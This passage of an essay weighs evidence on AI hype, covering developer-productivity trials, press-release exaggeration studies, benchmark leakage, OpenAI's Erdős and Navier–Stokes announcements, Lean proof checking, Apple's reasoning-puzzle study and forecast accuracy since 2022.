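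The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the measured change runs from 2 to 39 percent more time, so the true slowdown could have been close to zero, but a 20 percent saving was very unlikely. METR (2025) explained in August that it had considered putting only the overestimate in the title of its main chart. It decided against this because it would have played down a slowdown it had measured, even though it worried that people would read the result as a verdict on AI tools in general.

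METR did not vary what the developers heard about AI beforehand, so the trial can't show that hype caused their mistake. Becker and colleagues list excessive optimism among five likely causes of the slowdown, though. The developers were free to work without AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, but in the recordings they used it on about five in six of the tasks that allowed it. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

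### What later tools change

By the time people were citing the trial as evidence about AI, the tools had improved. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that those 10 took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

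These figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20 percent. If she keeps two of those four out of the experiment, the researchers will measure only 12.5 percent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

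METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models seem to speed developers up materially. The raw figures can't establish this, because both intervals include zero. But some developers turn down paid work to avoid programming without AI, which is some evidence that they value it, and the held-back tasks make a real speed-up more likely. Citing the 2025 result as a measurement of what AI does for programmers is no longer justified.

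Users' own estimates remain hard to interpret. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had tripled the speed of their work. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Both estimates can be right, since AI makes it easy to do things that were hardly worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. But METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also contain too many enthusiasts.

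Records of finished work give a smaller figure. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft from January to April. Those who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two programming agents, completed about 24 percent more pull requests than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits to a shared project, and it can be trivial or important. The engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, and Microsoft sells one of them because it owns GitHub.

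If AI triples the speed of 29 percent of someone's work and leaves the rest unchanged, total output rises by 24 percent. A person who notices the tripling and forgets the other 71 percent will greatly overestimate the effect on the whole job.

Doctors can be equally poor judges of how much time AI saves them. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes, and Microsoft advertised that its DAX Copilot saved five minutes per consultation. Lobentanzer reviews a randomised trial of 238 physicians in which DAX cut the time spent on notes by 1.7 percent, too little to distinguish from no effect. A rival scribe, Nabla, cut it by 9.5 percent. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving in those visits may have been larger. In another study, 86.5 percent of 252 physicians thought they were spending less time on documentation, but the savings they perceived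 were not associated with those researchers measured.

Lobentanzer concludes that expectations of AI tools consistently exceed the results, but users in the Copilot trial in the same review underestimated their gain. A safer conclusion is that people can't reliably judge how much time AI saves them, and that recently they have more often overestimated it.

### From press release to news story

Most people hear claims about AI through the news, and the best studies of how exaggeration gets into the news are about health. In one, published in the *BMJ* in 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University compared 462 press releases on health research that 20 British universities had issued in 2011 with the original papers and with 668 news stories.

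| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice than the paper gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claims of cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but much of what appeared in their stories was already in the universities' press releases. The study found little sign that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage. It was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the errors. A scientist who exaggerated to the press office may have said the same thing to reporters.

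In 2019 a group that included Sumner published a randomised trial in *BMC Medicine* using 312 health press releases from nine press offices. For some releases, the researchers suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, or an added caution about cause and effect. News headlines matched the evidence 56 percent of the time for releases assigned matched wording, and 52 percent for the others. The difference is small partly because press offices could ignore the suggestions, and some wrote cautiously without them. When the researchers compared releases by the wording they actually used, the figures were 60 and 32 percent, but that comparison was not randomised. Matched wording did not reduce news coverage.

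Part of this probably applies to AI. A reporter short of time will rely on the announcement whether it describes a diet or a language model, and an AI laboratory may lose as little by careful wording as a university does. But the exaggeration takes different forms. The closest parallel in AI to applying mouse results to people is treating a high test score as proof of general ability, which neither study examined. AI companies also publish directly to millions of people, and reporters can often try the product themselves, which they can't do with a cancer drug. Both studies looked only as far as the news stories, so they don't show what readers came to believe.

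Wilson recommends that language researchers tell reporters what they mean by words such as "predict" and "reason", and explain the benchmark behind a claim. The advice is sensible, but nobody has tested it in a comparable trial.

### Inflated results that passed review

Expert reviewers are supposed to catch exaggeration before publication. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University published a survey of data leakage, a common error that reviewers miss. Leakage happens when a program gets information during training that it should not have during testing. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, from medicine to political science, affecting 294 papers.

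Leakage can be as simple as having the same cases in the training data and the test. Suppose a program gets 60 percent of new cases right, but 30 percent of the test cases also appeared in its training data and it has memorised them. Its test score will be 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60, or 72 percent. In a subtler case, a program predicted which patients had high blood pressure partly from whether they were taking drugs for it.

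Kapoor and Narayanan looked more closely at several papers on predicting civil wars, which had reported that complex machine learning models did much better than older statistical methods. When they corrected the data leakage in these papers, the advantage disappeared.

Their count doesn't measure how common leakage is. It includes only errors that other researchers had already found, so it leaves out fields that nobody had checked. It also doesn't include the number of sound papers for each faulty one. And it doesn't show that reviewers approved these papers because they expected too much of AI. Leakage is hard to see in a manuscript, and a reviewer with no enthusiasm for machine learning could easily miss it.

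Language models have a similar problem, usually called contamination, because they train on so much text that it may include the questions on a test. Developers can also raise a score without copying any questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports a suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble the problems in SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. A model trained this way may do worse on other kinds of programming problems.

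Even a clean score can mislead if the test doesn't measure what its name suggests. Drew McDermott made the same complaint about programs in 1976. Branford and Kraft cite a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half either used a disputed definition of the ability they were testing or did not define it. Almost half had no argument or evidence that their questions measured that ability.

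Branford and Kraft then say that many benchmarks are largely useless and that claims of nearly human reasoning deserve scepticism because the people making those claims profit from them. The review supports a weaker conclusion, since a benchmark may track a real ability even if its makers never justified it. Within a few years of the jump in MATH scores, for example, AI systems were proving new theorems. Someone who had dismissed those scores because companies benefited from them would have been badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics. The lack of evidence for a benchmark is a good reason to check its scores against other tests and real work.

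### What the public believes

The American public is more worried about AI than enthusiastic. Wilson cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In Pew's 2021 survey, the figure was 37 percent. Kloft and colleagues cite British research that also found more fear than excitement. Experts are far more hopeful. In an April 2025 Pew report, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

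These polls are weak evidence of whether the public overestimates AI. People may tell Pew they are concerned because they believe the companies' claims and expect AI to do their jobs soon, or because they disbelieve those claims and think companies are forcing a bad product on them.

There is little causal evidence that company hype shapes what the public believes about AI. The rise in concern between 2021 and 2023 coincided with heavy promotion, but also with the release of ChatGPT, which let people try a capable system themselves, and with prominent warnings from scientists. A poll can't separate these influences. The placebo experiments randomly assign people to different descriptions, but they measure what people expect from one mouse or one puzzle program over the next few minutes, not what they believe about the future of AI.

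The experiment with the negative descriptions suggests that people start with high expectations that a few sentences can't easily change. It doesn't show whether those expectations came from advertising, films, news stories or useful experience with other software. At Microsoft, colleagues may have mattered more than any announcement. An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager were already using it as when none were. Murphy-Hill and colleagues could not assign people to teams at random, so some of the difference may be because the tool suited some teams' work better.

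## Announcing and disputing results in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI made two announcements about mathematics eleven months apart. It withdrew the first within days. Mathematicians soon agreed that the second was correct, though many were furious with the company.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, runs a website that lists them along with any solutions he knows of. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* puts the number of problems at 1,103.

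In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then made a stronger claim in a post quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, writing that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

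GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no published solution. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival company Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). The post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

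Sellke's sentence was true, but Weil described problems that Bloom's website listed as open as problems nobody had solved. The phrase "found solutions" made this easy, because it can mean either locating an answer or working one out. It was probably an honest mistake, since Weil had little to gain from a claim that Bloom could refute so quickly.

Bloom also called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "useful and impressive enough". Language models did solve open problems soon after the retraction, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from it that they couldn't. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions that one of the company's models disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. By that September, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*, AI had contributed substantially to solving dozens of Erdős problems within a year.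 Weil's claim was hype when he made it, but a similar claim would have been true less than a year later.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu \Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity (internal friction), and $f$ is any outside force, such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

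Proving any one of four statements solves the official problem. Statements A and B assert that the flow always stays smooth when there is no outside force. C and D assert that some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of Navier–Stokes statements C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set groups of AI agents, running on an unreleased model, to work on every open prize problem. Some groups tried to prove the Navier–Stokes statements and others tried to disprove them. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The researchers gave that solution to the other agents, moved most of their effort to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between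 groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text, while working on Navier–Stokes. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that this cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

This announcement was much more precise than Weil's post. OpenAI named the official statements it had proved, mentioned the outside force, and said it did not intend to claim the prize. It also published the proof in a form that a computer could check.

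The rumour had been about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had used AI to solve several related problems. Buckmaster believes OpenAI learned of their unusual approach and raced to finish first. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Understanding AI argues that using millions of dollars' worth of computing to scoop academics breaks the norms that let mathematicians share unfinished work.

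The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve for the idea, but not whether the proof is correct. Much of the general method was also public. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to build forces that make fluids blow up, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

### What a check in Lean establishes

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A person or an AI system uses it to write the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If a step is missing or wrong, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing it looks to a human reader.

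OpenAI's Lean proof took another 17 hours to produce, and it passed Lean's check. The written version is 166 pages long and hard to read, but NPR found few mathematicians who doubted the result. Because anyone could run the check, readers did not have to trust OpenAI, and its mistake about the Erdős problems gave them no reason to doubt this proof.

The kernel checks the theorem in the file, which may differ from the theorem people think they are reading. Suppose someone claims to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the file mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. Lean will accept an easy proof (10 is 1 plus 9, 12 is 1 plus 11, and so on) that doesn't prove the real conjecture. A file can also include as an axiom a statement that needs proof.

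People can check which axioms a Lean proof uses, and whether its statement matches the intended theorem, much faster than they can check a whole proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes an OpenAI release from August 2026 that listed twelve main theorems with the axioms each one used. Someone checking that the Lean versions matched the intended theorems had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

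Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem answers the question that mathematicians care about most. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI's proof needed a very contrived force, and three mathematicians soon proved that its method could not work without one. The proof still met the terms of the official problem, because Statement C allows such a force.

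### How mathematicians reacted

On 11 September the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) announced a declaration on mathematics and AI by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. The medallists wrote that AI companies' goals and those of mathematicians were "severely misaligned". They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

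Tao's signature stood out because, as Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

The medallists objected to what OpenAI was doing with a real ability, and did not accuse the company of exaggerating. Better proofs would therefore not resolve their objection, just as better programs could not have resolved Weizenbaum's moral objection to automated therapy. The medallists did have evidence for part of their objection. James Maynard, one of the signatories, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of the proof.

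At a conference in Heidelberg a week after the announcement, Jacob Tsimerman said that "the top line is getting buried a little bit". He said that AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem and that people had not learned from this what they should have about AI's capabilities. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and had joined OpenAI that July to work on safety, so he had an interest in how people saw the result, though anyone could check his claim.

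He was partly right. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone, so the main result had not been overlooked. But the NPR headline said that humanity had learned nothing so far, and its readers could easily have missed how much people had just learned about AI.

Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, dismissed the news as "some kind of PR". He said that the prize problems exist to bring new perspectives on many related questions, and that a long machine-made proof was unlikely to do this. AI companies did have a commercial motive, and Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematics as an unusual form of marketing for both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company can advertise with a correct proof, so the motive is not evidence against the result.

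General advice to distrust such companies could also mislead people. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, told policymakers "Don't believe the hype", as The Next Web reports. It warned that the technology industry had a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products could do. The incentive was real, but a policymaker who relied on that warning to judge what AI could do in mathematics would have been badly surprised three months later.

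### What Marcus said OpenAI had left out

On 21 September OpenAI announced that the same model had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not say which ones, so nobody outside the company could check the claim. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results.

Gary Marcus responded the next day. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that the real news was what OpenAI had not told people. His list included:

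- the procedure, such as whether the model wrote each proof in one attempt or kept revising it with Lean's help
- the model's architecture
- how OpenAI had trained it and what data it had used
- how often it failed.

He argued that without these facts, nobody could tell how well the system would work outside mathematics. It might be a step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean in a subject where computers can check the answers. This is a good question because a system that gives legal or medical advice can't test its answers the way this one can test its proofs.

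But OpenAI had disclosed more than Marcus acknowledged. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. It also said that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, as saying that people should treat this last claim as unverified until outsiders could use the model.

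*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63 percent of the 372 problems, about 234, fully solved. That puts the success rate at roughly 6 percent of the 4,000 problems, or 9 percent if partial results count. The true rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it thought significant.

Failed attempts raise the cost of getting a correct proof, but they don't make the proof less correct. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent nearly eleven times that per published result, or about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap for a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades.

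Marcus was right that important information was missing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say which problems the model had failed to solve. If it failed mostly in geometry, for example, knowing that would help people understand its limits.

Marcus's emphasis is harder to defend. Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Most researchers also expected such results to come much later. But fifteen months after Marcus's remark, hundreds of solved problems were news in themselves, and he could have acknowledged this before asking what else people needed to know.

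### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", a study of reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. To avoid the contamination that can affect ordinary mathematics tests, the researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time: the Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, river crossing and stacking blocks.

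In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Models had to list every move, and a single illegal move made the answer wrong.

On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better, but the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed completely, which the paper called an accuracy "collapse". As the puzzles approached that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

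Marcus asked in a headline whether this was "a knockout blow for LLMs". Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", and listed Anthropic's Claude as a co-author. He later said he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserved an answer.

One was that the models ran out of space. They could write at most about 64,000 tokens, and some ended their answers early with a note that the full list would be too long. The table assumes ten tokens per move, and its last column shows the chance of a perfect answer if a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time.

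| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |

On these figures, the list of moves first exceeds the limit at 13 discs, but the models in Apple's study were already failing at around eight to ten. The limit therefore can't have caused the first failures, though a model that drafted the list several times would reach the limit with fewer discs.

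The last column suggests a different problem with the word "collapse". A model with the same small chance of an error at every move will do well on short puzzles and fail almost every time on long ones, even if it understands the method equally well for both. This does not account for the models beginning to write less, so it is at most part of the explanation.

Lawsen also objected that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and certain people may not be together unless their partners are present. A boat that holds three can take at most five pairs across. Apple included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every answer to them as a failure. This was an error, but the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only eleven moves.

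Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of Apple's tests in July 2025, in "Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking". When the river-crossing puzzles had solutions, the model they tested solved versions with more than 100 pairs. It still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time. So Apple's river-crossing result depended heavily on how Apple had set up the test, while its Tower of Hanoi result largely held up.

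Lawsen had also found that models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi for 15 discs. A model that writes and runs a correct program has solved the puzzle for anyone who needs the solution, although critics could answer that it might be repeating the program from memory, since many textbooks include one.

Wilson makes a more general objection, which is that people fail at long puzzles too. The human brain also has limits on the complexity it can handle, he points out, yet nobody concludes that people cannot think. Marcus replied that ordinary computer programs had solved the Tower of Hanoi for decades, and that a machine meant to be as capable as people should not make such mistakes. His complaint about reliability is fair, but it does not support the claim in the paper's title.

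Apple's study gave good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in long, exact procedures when working without tools, but poor evidence about what later systems would do with tools. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents could run code, and Lean could catch any error in the final proof, so the system could succeed even if a single model sometimes made mistakes.

### Do people who warn about AI spread hype?

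In March 2026, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus accused people who warn that human-level AI is near of helping the companies they fear. He argued that their warnings gave AI companies free publicity, made them rich and encouraged governments to want the technology for war. He also feared that after enough false alarms nobody would listen when AGI did arrive. Warnings like these are an example of what the historian Lee Vinsel has called "criti-hype", criticism that takes a technology's promoters at their word.

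Marcus claimed both that the warnings exaggerated how soon human-level AI would come and that they helped the companies. Even good evidence that the warnings helped the companies would not show that they were exaggerated, because a true warning could also attract investors. Marcus offered little evidence for the size or direction of this effect. He wrote only that hype was "perhaps" part of the reason the US government was pursuing AI aggressively, and a government could have reached the same view by using the systems.

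To argue that the warnings were exaggerated, he quoted a list he had drafted in the summer of 2025. Citing the Apple study, he wrote that language models could not reliably count letters, follow the rules of chess or plan. He found it unbelievable that anyone would solve all of these problems within 24 to 36 months. He may still be right, since that period runs until the summer of 2028 and a single unsolved problem would be enough. But he also wrote that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists except in menial work, which was out of date in mathematics within months of the March post.

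Todd's October 2026 article answers the charge, though he did not write it as a reply to Marcus. He compared forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress. The main exception was company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had a stake in the answer, because in 2025 he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and readers had accused him of believing company hype. He did report his own errors, most of which were underestimates of progress.

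His evidence is a strong reason to doubt that people who expected fast progress were simply repeating hype. It does not show that human-level AI will arrive within a few years, so a warning that gave an early date could still prove exaggerated.

### Rules for people who announce results

The table compares OpenAI's three announcements on five points that outsiders needed to know.

| | Erdős post, October 2025 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | 372 results, October 2026 |
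|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Changed "listed as open" to "unsolved" | Named the official statements | Separated full and partial solutions |
| Earlier work | Missed the published solutions | Acknowledged Buckmaster and Alpöge | Promised better citations in future |
| Method | Not given | Agents, hours and tokens, but not the model's design | Average computing, with prompts for ten results at most |
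| Failures | Not given | Said it had tried all the open prize problems | Gave the number of attempts but did not list the failures |
| Check that others can repeat | None | Lean proof | Lean proofs for 42 percent by 10 October |

Anyone announcing a result should provide a check that outsiders can repeat, where one exists. This rule has the best support. Lean proofs persuaded mathematicians who distrusted OpenAI, because checking them doesn't require trusting the company. The October release adds only very weak evidence for the rule. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and that all three lacked Lean proofs, but 58 percent of the results lacked one, so three withdrawals chosen at random would all come from that group about a fifth of the time.

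Anyone announcing a result should also state the exact claim, in words no stronger than the evidence. The randomised trial of health press releases found that careful wording did not reduce news coverage, so the usual excuse for exaggeration is doubtful. Nobody has repeated the trial with AI companies, which may have more to gain from dramatic claims than universities do.

The Erdős episode is the main evidence for checking earlier work. As a single case, it can't show how common such mistakes are, but it does show how easy the check can be, since a message to Bloom would have prevented the embarrassment.

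Developers should publish failure rates because successes are hard to interpret without them. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If there were none, the model could solve almost any problem of that kind, but if there were a thousand, the ten successes were rare exceptions.

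A test that outsiders set in advance avoids this difficulty. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published ten research problems for the First Proof challenge and gave everyone a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers its attempts at all ten, so readers could also see the failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI models solved more than half of the problems, but with varying amounts of human help. Even with a test like this, readers need a clear account of the method to tell how much the models did alone.

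Companies are often slow to publish the methods behind their results. Scientific American reports that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish those behind AlphaProof, which had solved three hard competition problems in 2024. Disclosure matters because it very likely helps others judge what a success implies about other tasks, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

### Outside advice and legal limits

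After the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid, offer advice to any AI company and publish their recommendations, but they have no power over what a company does. OpenAI said the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new results.

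The group asked companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing they used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed some of this advice in October. It published the proofs and average computing figures but withheld the model's name and most of the prompts.

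It is too early to say whether the group reduces exaggeration, and its existence has already caused one misunderstanding. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group had stressed that taking part did not mean it had validated the October results. Engadget nevertheless wrote that the group had confirmed them. A company that consults outside experts should therefore say exactly what they checked.

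Wilson suggests that researchers talking to reporters replace words such as "think" with less human ones where possible, and otherwise accept the metaphor and then explain what the system can't do. He also suggests mentioning older successes such as spam filters and searchable scanned books, which show that research takes time to become useful. He admits that one careful researcher is unlikely to change what the public thinks of the field.

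US consumer protection law covers some of the clearest cases. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, acted against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. Independent testing had found the detector 53 percent accurate on general text, barely better than chance. The FTC's order barred the company from claiming, without reliable evidence, that its detectors work. The agency had earlier acted against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

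That month federal prosecutors also charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged he had told investors that AI made the purchases when workers in the Philippines were making them by hand.

These cases all concern what a product could do when the company was selling it or raising money for it. A regulator can test a detector, but has much less evidence for judging an executive's prediction of human-level AI in three years. It is unclear whether the cases have made other companies more careful.

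### Rules for critics

Critics should first concede what the evidence shows. In October 2025, Thomas Bloom praised GPT-5's literature search but rejected the claim that it had solved the Erdős problems, and OpenAI staff apologised. In the 1960s, Hubert Dreyfus had made the weakness of chess programs part of his case against AI, so when he lost a game to one, his critics could use the loss to avoid his better arguments. These examples suggest that conceding a point makes the remaining criticism harder to dismiss, but they are only anecdotes, and Bloom's correction was also unusually easy to verify.

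Critics who run their own tests should make sure that a capable system could pass. Apple's unsolvable puzzles show this most clearly, because the error let defenders of the models dismiss the whole study, including the part that was still valid. Apple would have caught the error by solving every puzzle once by ordinary means, such as a short program. Critics should also name the model they tested, as Bowman advises, and say whether it could use tools.

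The last rule is to name a test and a date. No result can refute the claim that "language models do not really reason", because a critic can always say that the latest success was not real reasoning. Marcus has sometimes followed this rule. In December 2024 he made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI systems could do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The list included understanding a new film and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A bet lets other people find out who was wrong, although it does not make a forecast more accurate.

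He could treat his October question the same way. If he suspects that OpenAI's model works only where a computer can check the answers, he could choose a subject without such checks, say which experts would judge the work, and state how well the model would have to do by a given month for him to change his mind.

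## How forecasts made since 2022 have scored

Since 2022, several research groups have asked people for dated, numerical predictions of AI progress and published the results. They chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, so their records test forecasters better than a list of failed predictions compiled afterwards.

### The Brier score

A common way to grade a probability is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, the score is

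$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

In July 2025 an AI system from Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. In 2022 a group of superforecasters had given this result a probability of 2.3 percent, and a group of experts 8.6 percent.

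| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² | 0.95 |
| Experts, 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² | 0.84 |
| Someone with no idea, 50% | (0.5 − 1)² | 0.25 |

The formula rewards honesty. Suppose someone believes the chance is $q$ but states $p$. The score she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Her choice of $p$ affects only the term $(p-q)^2$, which is smallest when $p = q$, so exaggerating in either direction worsens her expected score.

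One bad score proves little, since an event with a true probability of 2.3 percent still happens about one time in 43. The Brier score also understates the difference between the two groups' forecasts. The experts gave the gold medal a probability 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, someone who trusted both groups equally on this question beforehand should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1.

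### The 2022 tournament

Both forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted threats from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four tests of AI. (QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages.)

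| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so the superforecasters made something closer to one mistake than to four. Their forecasts would put the chance of all four results at 1 in 32,000 if the results were independent, and at 2.3 percent, or 1 in 43, if a gold medal guaranteed the other three. The right figure is somewhere between these, so the superforecasters probably had a mistaken view of AI and were not just unlucky.

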